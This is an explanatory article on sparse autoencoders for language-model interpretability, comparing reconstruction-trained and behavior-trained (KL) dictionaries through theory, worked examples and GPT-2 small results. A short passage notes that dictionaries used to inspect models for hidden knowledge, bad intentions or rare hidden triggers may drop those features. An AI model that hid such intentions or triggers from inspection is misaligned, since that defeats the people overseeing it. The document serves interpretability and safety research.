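# Sparse dictionaries trained to reconstruct activations versus sparse dictionaries trained to preserve model behavior

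## What sparse dictionaries are and what they can be trained to preserve

A sparse dictionary is a tool for studying the inside of a neural network. The network holds a long list of numbers at any point in its computation, and the dictionary rewrites that list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers then try to work out what each direction represents, which might be French text or the word "by" in film credits. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. Most of it concerns language models, and the most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

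Training a dictionary requires a standard for what counts as a good sum. The usual standard is that the sum should closely match the original numbers. The alternative is that the network should make the same predictions when the sum replaces the original numbers. A perfect dictionary would meet both standards, but real dictionaries always leave some error, and an error that is large by one standard can be small by the other.

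### Activations, features and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer for one token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, has twelve layers and passes 768 numbers per token from each layer to the next.

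Each layer of such a network has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which processes each token separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it receives. The running total is called the *residual stream*, and dictionaries are usually fit to it.

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the coming output, that the network represents in these numbers. One might hope to find features by looking at single neurons. This often fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

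$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $d$ is larger than the number of dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, so a measurement along one picks up a little of the others. This is called *interference*.

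Interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one token. Suppose two features share a single dimension and take only positive values, one pushing the number up and the other pushing it down. A reading of +3 then means that the first feature is present at strength 3, and −2 means that the second is present at strength 2. The readings are ambiguous only when both features are present together. Reading the values back requires a function that cuts off at zero. Shi and colleagues report that such a function recovers both features almost completely as they become rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The cut-off at zero also distinguishes a sparse autoencoder from an ordinary linear decomposition.

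### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

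ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*. For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with that latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a bias that acts much like a threshold, and applies ReLU. The decoder multiplies each latent by its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is one of the dictionary's directions, and sums the results. People train these dictionaries in the hope that each latent matches a feature of the network, but it may not.

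Sparse dictionaries typically have many more latents than the activations have dimensions. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) started with 46,080 latents for the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small, or sixty per dimension. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

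Nothing in the formula so far makes $z$ sparse, so the ReLU version needs a penalty in the training loss, usually the sum of the latents' absolute values, written $\|z\|_1$. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in jumps and gives no gradient. The $\|z\|_1$ penalty can cause shrinkage, where training lowers the penalty by making every active latent a little too small, even when the right latents are active. Training could also lower the penalty while keeping the same reconstruction, by making the latents smaller and the decoder columns longer. Braun and colleagues prevent this by fixing every column at length one.

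The TopK version does without the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The researcher then sets the number of active latents, and the training loss can be the reconstruction error alone. In practice, researchers usually add an auxiliary term to revive "dead" latents, which have stopped firing. Without such measures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die.

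The encoder's design and the training target are separate choices that can be combined freely. Shi and colleagues point out that a redesigned encoder (the "gated" SAE) and training on behavior each roughly halve the number of active latents relative to the plain ReLU baseline, and that no matched comparison of the two exists. Beating that baseline therefore does not show that training on behavior helps more than redesigning the encoder.

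### Measuring what a dictionary preserves

L0, the average number of active latents per token, is the first number to check, because no other score means much without it. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) includes a baseline built from principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along its directions of greatest variance. The baseline reconstructs activations perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions, so it has simplified nothing. A low L0 is not enough either, since, as Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation using a single latent for each and contain no structure of interest. Researchers therefore compare whole curves of accuracy against L0. Braun and colleagues also count the latents that ever fire over a sample of 500,000 tokens, to measure how large a vocabulary the dictionary needs.

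Accuracy can mean how closely the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ matches the activation $x$. The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared distance $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$, averaged over tokens. Since its size depends on the scale of the activations, Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always guessing the average activation. Explained variance is roughly one minus this ratio, the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

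It can also mean accuracy about behavior. To measure this, one runs the network on some text up to the dictionary's layer, replaces each activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and runs the remaining layers on the reconstructions. The network's weights stay fixed. This intervention produces new next-token probabilities, $\hat{y}$, which one compares with the original probabilities, $y$.

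Two comparisons are common. The *cross-entropy loss increase* depends only on the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text, and the increase is how much the loss rises after the replacement. *KL divergence* compares the probabilities of every possible next token. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between each token's two probabilities, weighted by one of the two distributions. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero only if the distributions are identical.

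The replacement can change the network's predictions without changing the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the original network gives "cat", "dog" and "horse" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and after the replacement they are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the next word is "cat", the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is about 0.04 nats. Over a large body of text, the average increase in loss would equal the average KL divergence if the network's original probabilities exactly matched the true frequencies of words. They don't, so a replacement can lower the loss on some passages while altering what the network does. KL divergence is the stricter measure of whether the dictionary has preserved behavior.

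Raw values are hard to judge, and many papers convert them to a percentage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the *loss recovered* as

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\text{reconstruction}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{original})}{\mathrm{CE}(\text{zeros}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{original})}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}(\text{zeros})$ is the loss after replacing the activation with a vector of zeros. A dictionary that always returns zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. The KL score, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives it, has the same form: one minus the ratio of the KL divergence under reconstruction to the KL divergence under zeros.

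These percentages make reconstructions seem better than they are, because setting the residual stream to zero damages a language model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. The 16-million-latent dictionary of Gao and colleagues recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, yet with that dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Some researchers use the average activation instead of zeros as the baseline, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with these. The increase in loss, in nats, is safer to compare across papers, provided the model and the text are the same.

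### The training objectives, term by term

In the standard method, which Braun and colleagues call *local* training, the loss contains the squared error at the dictionary's own layer and the sparsity penalty:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

The coefficient $\phi$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Once the activations have been computed, training does not use the rest of the network, so the later layers could be deleted.

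Pure *end-to-end* (e2e) training removes the squared error and puts the change in output in its place:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

The loss now depends on the layers between the dictionary and the output. Their weights stay fixed, but the gradient passes back through them to reach the dictionary. No term in the loss directly penalizes differences between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. $\hat{x}$ can be much shorter than $x$, or point in a different direction, without raising the loss, as long as the final probabilities match the original model's.

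Braun and colleagues saw a danger in this freedom. The reconstruction might lead to the right output by a route through the later layers that the network does not normally take, for instance by exploiting some transformation that usually serves another purpose. Latents found in this way would describe a computation that never happens in the original network. Their remedy, *e2e+downstream* training, adds a penalty on the activations at the layers that follow:

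$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\big\|\hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)}\big\|_2^2$$

Here $l$ is the dictionary's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $x^{(k)}$ and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the replacement. The sum starts at $l+1$, deliberately omitting a reconstruction term at the dictionary's own layer so that the dictionary can "clear out" features with no function. Adding that term is one of the variations the paper suggests but does not test.

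A further objective does have that term. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, combines the KL divergence with the squared error at the same layer:

$$L_{\text{KL+MSE}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y)\Big)$$

The loss combines KL divergence with squared error, on the reasoning that neither is enough alone. KL divergence lets the reconstruction drift from the original activations, because many different activations lead to similar outputs, and squared error does not account for what the network's predictions depend on. ReLU dictionaries add a sparsity penalty to this loss, which TopK dictionaries do not need.

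| Objective | Error at the dictionary's own layer | Error at later layers | Change in output (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | yes | no | no |
| End-to-end | no | no | yes |
| E2e+downstream | no | yes | yes |
| KL plus same-layer MSE | yes | no | yes |

The terms used in the literature do not distinguish these training objectives. Karvonen describes the method of Braun and colleagues as "KL+MSE loss throughout training". That is true of e2e+downstream training only if "MSE" means error at later layers, and it is not true of pure end-to-end training at all. Readers who take the phrase literally will think the 2024 dictionaries had to reproduce the activations at their own layer, a requirement the method was designed to avoid. The distinction affects which features a dictionary drops, because a squared-error term at the dictionary's own layer penalizes every missing component of the activation,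 whether or not the output depends on it.

The weights on the terms matter as well as the terms. KL divergence is measured in nats and squared error in squared units of activation, so there is no natural way to weight one against the other. Karvonen saw the ratio between them range from 50 to 1,000 across settings, and recomputes $\alpha$ on every batch so that both terms contribute equally. Training has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant, since otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out of its own term. Braun and colleagues chose fixed weights by hand, setting $\beta$ to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 of GPT-2 small and to 0.05 at layer 10, and they say they did not search hard for better values. "E2e+downstream" is thus a family of objectives, and the version used at layer 10 is much closer to pure end-to-end training than the one used at layer 6.

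### A predecessor that changed the network too

Training a sparse bottleneck on a network's own task predates end-to-end SAEs. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted a "codebook" of learned vectors at each layer of a language model. Each codebook picks the $k$ vectors closest in angle to the activation and passes on their unweighted sum. Because each vector is either on or off, this is a tighter bottleneck than an SAE.

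Their training loss combined next-token cross-entropy with a squared-error term that kept the codes close to the activations they replaced. Unlike the methods above, this training could also change the network's own weights. A 24-layer model with 410 million parameters and eight codes active at each attention head reached a loss of 2.74 on Wikipedia text, compared with 2.41 for the same model finetuned without codebooks.

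Tamkin and colleagues also tried freezing the weights and training the codebooks only on reconstruction, and performance was significantly worse. Because that trial both froze the weights and dropped the output loss, it left open whether a dictionary trained with an output loss could work in a frozen network. Braun and colleagues showed that it could. Freezing the weights is worth some effort because a codebook model is a new network that has adapted to its bottleneck, so its codes may not describe the original network.

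### Why training on behavior costs more

Local training is convenient because researchers can collect the activations before training any dictionary. They run the network over a large body of text, only as far as the chosen layer, then store and shuffle the activations. They can train any number of dictionaries on the same stored activations.

Training on output loses all of these advantages. Each step needs one forward pass to get the original probabilities, another with the reconstruction in place, and a backward pass to carry the gradient from the output to the dictionary. Karvonen estimates that together these take four times the computation of a single forward pass. The activations can no longer be shuffled, because attention mixes information between tokens and the text has to stay in order, so each batch is full of related activations from the same passages. And because the reconstruction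 depends on the dictionary being trained, its effect on the later layers has to be computed separately for every dictionary. For six dictionaries at a middle layer, Karvonen multiplies four for the extra passes, two for running the whole network instead of half, and six for the lost sharing, which gives 48 times the computation. This increase applies only to the part of training that runs the language model, and updating the dictionary takes the same computation as before.

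The measured increase in training time is smaller. On GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues needed 3 hours 45 minutes to train a local dictionary at layer 2 and 12 hours 24 minutes to train an end-to-end one. At layer 10, the times were 5 hours 19 minutes and 10 hours 12 minutes. The gap narrows with depth, as one would expect, because the gradient has fewer layers to cross. The downstream terms added only minutes because end-to-end training already computes the later activations.

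### What turns on the choice

On GPT-2 small, behavior-trained dictionaries needed fewer than half as many active latents as reconstruction-trained ones to preserve the same share of the network's performance. Braun and colleagues raise the concern that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes the target. They answer that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimize for that directly. This is a fair defense of the target, but it doesn't make the score stronger evidence, because a dictionary trained on KL divergence was always likely to do well on KL divergence. Comparisons on other measures, such as known features, interventions and readouts, therefore need to be considered separately.

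That depends on what each objective misses. Squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, while KL divergence weights it by how much it affects the model's output. A dictionary with a limited number of active latents has to leave something out, and what it leaves out depends on the weighting. The same choice arises for transcoders, which are dictionaries that replace a layer's computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders both ways in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

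The choice of training objective matters most in practice for safety. People who inspect a model for hidden knowledge or bad intentions are looking for features that may rarely show in what it writes. Such a feature could be present in the activations even if removing it barely changes the output on the text being examined. An objective that penalizes only changes in output does little to make the dictionary keep that feature.

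## Theory: what each objective is free to discard

Let $d = \hat{x} - x$ be the error in a dictionary's reconstruction of an activation. The squared error is $d^\top d$, which depends only on the size of $d$. KL divergence also depends on the direction of $d$, because the later layers of the network amplify some changes in the activation and damp others. When $d$ is small, a short calculation shows how its direction affects the KL divergence, and therefore which features a dictionary can drop with little increase in each loss.

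### The cost of a small error

The later layers turn an activation into a *logit* for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities. Write $z$ for the logits, $p$ for the probabilities and $A(z) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$ for the logarithm of that sum. If the error changes the logits by $\delta$, the KL divergence between the original and the new probabilities is exactly

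$$\mathrm{KL} = A(z+\delta) - A(z) - p^\top \delta$$

The gradient of $A$ is $p$ itself, so in a Taylor expansion the first-order term cancels against $p^\top\delta$. The leading term that remains comes from the second derivatives of $A$:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\,\delta$$

The result is the same to this order whichever of the two distributions weights the divergence. The formula is standard in work on steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes; *FishBack* (2026) relies on it, for example. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that the expression on the right is half the variance of the change in a token's logit, when the token is drawn at random using the model's own probabilities. If every logit rises by the same amount, the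 variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same. A small change to the logit of a very unlikely token also adds almost nothing to the variance.

In the earlier example, "dog" and "horse" swapped probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and their logits moved by −0.405 and +0.405. Half the variance is 0.0403 nats, close to the exact divergence of 0.0405 nats.

It remains to connect the logits to the activation. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of slopes that give the change in each logit per unit change in each coordinate of the activation. For a small error, $\delta \approx Jd$, and therefore

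$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top G\, d, \qquad G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

The matrix $G$ is the *pullback Fisher metric*. Fisher information measures how easily one can tell apart two nearby probability distributions, and the pullback expresses this measure in terms of changes in the activations. For a direction $v$ of length one, $v^\top G v$ is the output's sensitivity to changes along $v$. An error of length $s$ along $v$ gives a loss of $s^2$ under squared error, whatever the direction, and $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,v^\top G v$ under KL, which weights the error by that sensitivity.

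The rankings would agree if every direction had the same sensitivity. But in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) puts the ratio of the largest sensitivity to the smallest in real models at 100,000 to 10 million. The sensitivities are most unequal in the early and middle layers, so the two objectives should disagree most there. The inequality shrinks toward the output.

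$G$ also has terms that link one direction to another, and under KL these let a dictionary merge features that have the same effect on the output. Suppose two orthogonal features raise the logit of "Paris" equally, one when the text asks for the capital of France and the other when it mentions the Eiffel Tower. A dictionary could use a single latent for both, pointing along the second feature. When the first feature is present at strength 1, the reconstruction contains the second instead. The squared error is 2, but if nothing else in the network depends on which feature was present, the output does not change and KL does not penalize the lost distinction.

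### Room for one of two features

Consider two features at right angles, A and B, and a sparsity budget that allows only one of them. A is large but has little influence, with a mean square of 9 and a sensitivity of 0.01. B is small and influential, with a mean square of 1 and a sensitivity of 4. Omitting a feature leaves an error equal to the feature itself, which gives these costs:

| Feature omitted | Squared error | KL (nats) | Squared error + α × KL |
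|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | ½ × 9 × 0.01 = 0.045 | 9 + 0.045α |
| B | 1 | ½ × 1 × 4 = 2 | 1 + 2α |

A reconstruction-trained dictionary drops direction B because it contributes little to the activations' variance, even though it affects the model's output. A behavior-trained dictionary drops direction A, which has high variance but little effect on the output. Braun and colleagues found a direction much like A at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. It was present in their local dictionary, which was trained on reconstruction, but mostly missing from their e2e+downstream one.

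Adding the two losses together still forces a choice between A and B. The combined loss is lower for keeping A when α is below 8/1.955, or about 4.1, and lower for keeping B when α is above it. Karvonen's rule resets α on every batch so that both terms contribute equally, but the α it sets depends on what the dictionary already omits. If the dictionary omits A, the errors are 9 and 0.045, so the rule sets α to 200, where omitting A gives the lower loss. If it omits B, the errors are 1 and 2, so the rule sets α to 0.5, where omitting B gives the lower loss. In this small example either choice sustains itself, and the result depends on where training starts.

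Squared error arguably gets the ranking wrong because it depends on the network's coordinates. Picozzi notes that the same input–output function can exist in many coordinate systems. Suppose someone shrinks the A direction tenfold in the activations and compensates by multiplying it by ten in the later layers. The network still computes the same function, but A now has a mean square of 0.09 and a sensitivity of 1. A dictionary trained on squared error would now drop A instead of B, even though the KL divergence from omitting A is still 0.045.

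This is a good reason not to treat a feature's size as a measure of its importance, but a weaker reason to use $G$ instead. A feature that has no effect on the output has length zero under $G$ in every coordinate system, even if it is the feature someone inspecting the model hopes to find.

How often a feature occurs also matters, because squared error is averaged over all tokens. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves that when features are sparse enough, the squared-error loss is close to a weighted sum with one term per feature. Each weight is the probability that the feature occurs alone, times the feature's mean square when present. A feature of strength 3 that occurs on one token in 10,000 contributes at most 0.0009. KL divergence is also averaged over tokens, so it protects rare features no more than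 squared error does.

### How sparsity turns indifference into removal

If a feature has zero sensitivity, the KL loss is the same with or without it, so that loss provides no gradient toward keeping or dropping the feature. The sparsity penalty pushes the dictionary to drop it.

Take a feature with strength $s$ on some token and sensitivity $g$, and a latent that represents it with strength $z$. The loss on that token is $(s-z)^2 + \phi z$ under squared error and $\tfrac{1}{2}g(s-z)^2 + \phi z$ under KL. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best value of $z$:

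$$z_{\text{MSE}} = s - \frac{\phi}{2}, \qquad z_{\text{KL}} = s - \frac{\phi}{g}$$

If the result is negative, the best value is zero. The amount subtracted is the shrinkage that the $\|z\|_1$ penalty causes. Under squared error, the shrinkage is the same for every feature, while under KL it grows as the sensitivity falls.

Let $\phi$ be 0.1, and suppose A has strength 3 and B has strength 1. Under squared error both features survive, A at 2.95 and B at 0.95. Under KL, B survives at 0.975, but A would need a strength above 10 to appear. A is lost even though there is room for both features this time, because representing it in full would add 0.3 to the penalty and reduce the KL by only 0.045 nats.

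A TopK dictionary has no such penalty, but it has only $k$ slots per token. A latent for A may take a slot where a latent for B would have reduced the KL loss by 2 nats. On a token where fewer than $k$ features affect the output, the dictionary has spare slots and may still represent A, but the KL loss doesn't train it to do so accurately.

The calculation above is the same for rare and common features, because a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 adds to the penalty, or takes up a slot, only on that token. But the dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so rare features may not get one. Hidden triggers that hardly ever occur in the training text are therefore at risk under either objective, while a common feature with no influence on the output is at risk mainly under KL.

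### Testing the approximation

Picozzi tested the formula on 11 models from six families by making small changes to activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted constant. Because the changes were deliberately small, the close match mostly confirms that the calculus is right.

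A second experiment is more relevant to dictionaries, because removing a latent is a change of realistic size. Picozzi took a TopK dictionary for layer 12 of the open model Pythia-410M and set one active latent at a time to zero, for a total of 303 ablations of 57 latents, on texts separate from those used to select the latents. The Spearman rank correlation with the exact KL divergence was 0.997 for the predicted effect, $\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top G d$, and 0.896 for the latent's activation size.

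The first figure supports the two-feature calculation, which treats the effect of omitting a feature as half its squared size times sensitivity. If the dictionary's directions all have the same length, as is usual, ranking latents by activation size is the same as ranking them by the squared error that removing them would cause. The second figure, a correlation of 0.896, therefore means that the two objectives would rank these latents in mostly the same order, and that pairs like A and B are extreme cases. But the sample contains only latents that a dictionary had already learned, and reconstruction training tends to miss small, influential features like B.

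It is less clear how much the difference between the metrics matters for whole dictionaries. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, call this difference an "objective-metric mismatch". Training minimizes Euclidean distance, but two activations that are close by that measure can be far apart under the pullback metric, and vice versa. They did not compute the pullback metric because it requires the Jacobian at every activation, which takes a lot of computation for a language model. Their experiments concern a separate problem, that activations may lie along curved surfaces while a dictionary can only add up straight directions. When they trained dictionaries on 150 synthetic surfaces, curvature governed the error that remained at the largest dictionary size.

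That result still bears on the choice of objective. If curvature leaves some error at every practical dictionary size, the objective determines where that error falls, so we can't rely on a larger dictionary to keep both A and B and make the choice unimportant.

### Where the approximation fails

Real dictionaries make sizable errors. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained dictionaries with an explained variance of about 0.77. The remaining 23% of the variance means that a typical error is about half as long as the typical distance between an activation and the mean activation.

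For errors that large, the formula can give a value that is far too low or far too high. Suppose a token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and an error raises its logit by 10. The formula gives 0.005 nats, but the true divergence is 1.16, because the token is now more likely than all the others together. If two tokens each have a probability of one half and one logit rises by 10, the formula gives 12.5 nats, but the true divergence is 4.3.

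A feature that suppresses an output token has low sensitivity while it is active, because the token then has almost no probability. Removing the feature could still change the output a great deal. End-to-end training would account for that change because it computes the KL divergence exactly, but a researcher who ranked features by $G$ could miss it.

Entesari and colleagues confirm that neither the true KL divergence nor its approximation bounds the other. But they prove that, for errors in the last activation before the logits, both are at most a fixed multiple of the squared error. A small enough squared error in that activation therefore guarantees a small KL divergence, but the squared error can be large even when the KL divergence is small.

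Picozzi attributes the formula's first correction to the skew of the logit changes and the nonlinearity of the later layers. In a check on four prompts with Pythia-410M, accounting for skew alone left an average error of 0.345 in this correction, and also accounting for the nonlinearity reduced the error to 0.0176.

$G$ also varies by input. If the model is choosing between two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, a given change in their logits raises the loss about 25 times as much as when the model is 99% sure of one of them. The same feature can therefore be worth a latent on one token but not on the next. An error at one token can also affect predictions at later tokens through attention, and a full calculation would add up all of these effects. Which features a behavior-trained dictionary keeps depends on their average influence over its training text, and their influence outside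 that text doesn't count.

Layer normalization creates a further gap between the two objectives. Each sublayer of a modern language model rescales its input to a standard length, so its computation depends almost entirely on the activation's direction. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens, the KL divergence was 219 times as large as when they swapped the lengths. A reconstruction with the right direction but the wrong length may therefore have a low KL divergence despite a high squared error.

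The $\|z\|_1$ penalty favors shorter reconstructions, and end-to-end dictionaries shrink them much more than local ones do. Braun and colleagues measured the length of the reconstruction relative to the original activation, excluding the first token of each text, where activations are unusually large. For local dictionaries at layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, the average ratios were 0.98, 0.92 and 0.91. For pure end-to-end dictionaries they were 0.67, 0.31 and 0.15. The average end-to-end error at layer 10 was therefore at least 85% as long as the activation, far too large for any small-error formula to apply, yet the network's cross-entropy loss rose by only 0.13 nats. Length still matters somewhat, because later sublayers add their outputs to the residual stream at roughly full size, so shrinking the reconstruction changes the proportion of old to new information.

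### Many dictionaries, one loss

Neither objective determines a unique dictionary, even when its loss reaches zero. Every dictionary with zero squared error also has zero KL. KL can also be zero when the reconstruction differs from the activation, so pure end-to-end training allows more solutions than reconstruction training does.

Tang and colleagues show that when a dictionary has more latents than there are true features, many settings of its weights give zero squared-error loss, and some of them recover none of the features. For example, suppose the true features point along the two axes of a plane, and a ReLU dictionary has three latents. One latent points diagonally between the features, and the other two point in opposite directions along the other diagonal. The dictionary can rebuild each feature exactly from two latents, but no latent points along a feature.

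Sparsity helps here because the diagonal dictionary uses two latents for each feature when one is enough, so its $\|z\|_1$ penalty is 1.41 instead of 1. But sparsity can also favor a misleading dictionary, as in *feature absorption*, which Tang and colleagues discuss. For example, a latent for dogs might respond to every breed except border collies, which have their own latent. If the collie latent's direction already includes the "dog" component, only one latent has to fire on a text about collies, while a dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "border collie" would use two.

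Training can also stop short of the best solution. In an example from Tang and colleagues, two features are equally common and equally strong, and only one latent may fire at a time. The first latent responds to both features and returns their average, while the second is dead. The loss is 1, although a loss of 0 is possible. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce it. A latent that represented the first feature perfectly and ignored the second would also have a loss of 1, so squared error does not favor it over the blend. No single latent can do better, so the loss can fall only if the dead latent revives.

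Tang and colleagues prove that such a trap exists for every way of dividing the features among the latents in which some latent covers several features, provided an encoder can produce that division. In support, they report that reviving dead latents lowered the final loss of a dictionary with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the training run had been stuck in such a trap.

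The theorems also assume extreme sparsity. Each of $n$ features may be present on at most one token in $n$, or about one feature per token, whereas real dictionaries use tens of latents per token. When features are as frequent as this assumption allows, the guaranteed bound on the approximation error is at least as large as the largest possible loss.

No comparable theory covers KL. With the encoder fixed, squared error is a convex function of the decoder's weights, so any local minimum over those weights is a global minimum. KL loses this convexity because the decoder's output passes through the nonlinear layers that follow.

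Two dictionaries with the same reconstruction error and sparsity can contain different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes training dictionaries to preserve chosen readouts, proves this with a two-dimensional example. Two reconstructions have the same squared error and one active latent per data point, but one distorts the first coordinate and the other the second. A property that depends on the first coordinate is easier to recover from the second reconstruction.

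Naihin and Stambler found a similar effect in a real model, Qwen3-8B. They kept the squared-error loss and changed only the encoder, so that latents responded mainly to the direction of an activation and much less to its length. Explained variance was 0.771 with the new encoder and 0.770 with the ordinary one, and the KL scores differed by at most 0.001. But when they used the single best latent to detect a labeled concept, average accuracy over eight tasks was 0.813 with the new encoder and 0.667 with the ordinary one. Much of the ordinary dictionary consisted of latents that responded to activation length. Reweighting the training loss barely narrowed the gap, so the objective does not explain every missing feature.

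Dictionaries trained purely end-to-end should vary the most between random seeds, because their loss constrains them least. Braun and colleagues found that the features of these dictionaries changed a good deal from seed to seed, while those of local and e2e+downstream dictionaries were much more stable. The penalty on later activations in e2e+downstream training seems to remove much of the extra freedom.

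## Matched training runs on GPT-2 small

The two-feature example shows which features a dictionary could drop under each loss, but dictionaries trained on a real network may drop different ones. Braun and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison, training local, end-to-end and e2e+downstream dictionaries on the same network with the same encoder and text.

### Design

They placed dictionaries in the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting the first layer as 0. Each dictionary started with sixty latents per dimension and trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 410 million tokens, from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. All three types used a ReLU encoder and the $\|z\|_1$ penalty. For each layer and loss, they trained dictionaries with a range of sparsity coefficients to get a curve of accuracy against L0. They scored most of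 these dictionaries on 500 other passages, on which GPT-2 small itself has a cross-entropy loss of 3.139 nats.

Braun and colleagues chose the architecture and training settings that gave local training its best curve, then reused them for the other two types, so any advantage from the settings went to local training. They also tried giving local training more computation, but neither widening the dictionary to 100 times the width of the residual stream nor doubling the text to 800,000 passages noticeably improved its curve. At layer 6, a standard local run took 4 hours 45 minutes on one GPU, an end-to-end run 11 hours 20 minutes and an e2e+downstream run 11 hours 24 minutes. A local run on twice the text therefore takes most of the time of an end-to-end run and still performs worse.

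### Fewer latents for the same loss

To compare the dictionaries in detail, they picked one of each type per layer with roughly equal increases in cross-entropy loss:

| Layer | Training | L0 | Live latents | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | E2e+downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
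| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | E2e+downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | E2e+downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6, the local dictionary needs 69.4 active latents per token to preserve the model's predictions about as well as the end-to-end dictionary does with 27.5. The e2e+downstream dictionary uses 36.8 and preserves the predictions slightly better than either.

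One can also hold L0 roughly fixed and compare the damage. On the layer-6 curves, for L0 between 50 and 300, both behavior-trained types raised the loss by less than 45% as much as local dictionaries did. Individual dictionaries with similar L0 show how this varies with depth. Each cell gives the loss increase in nats, with L0 in brackets:

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | E2e+downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
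| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

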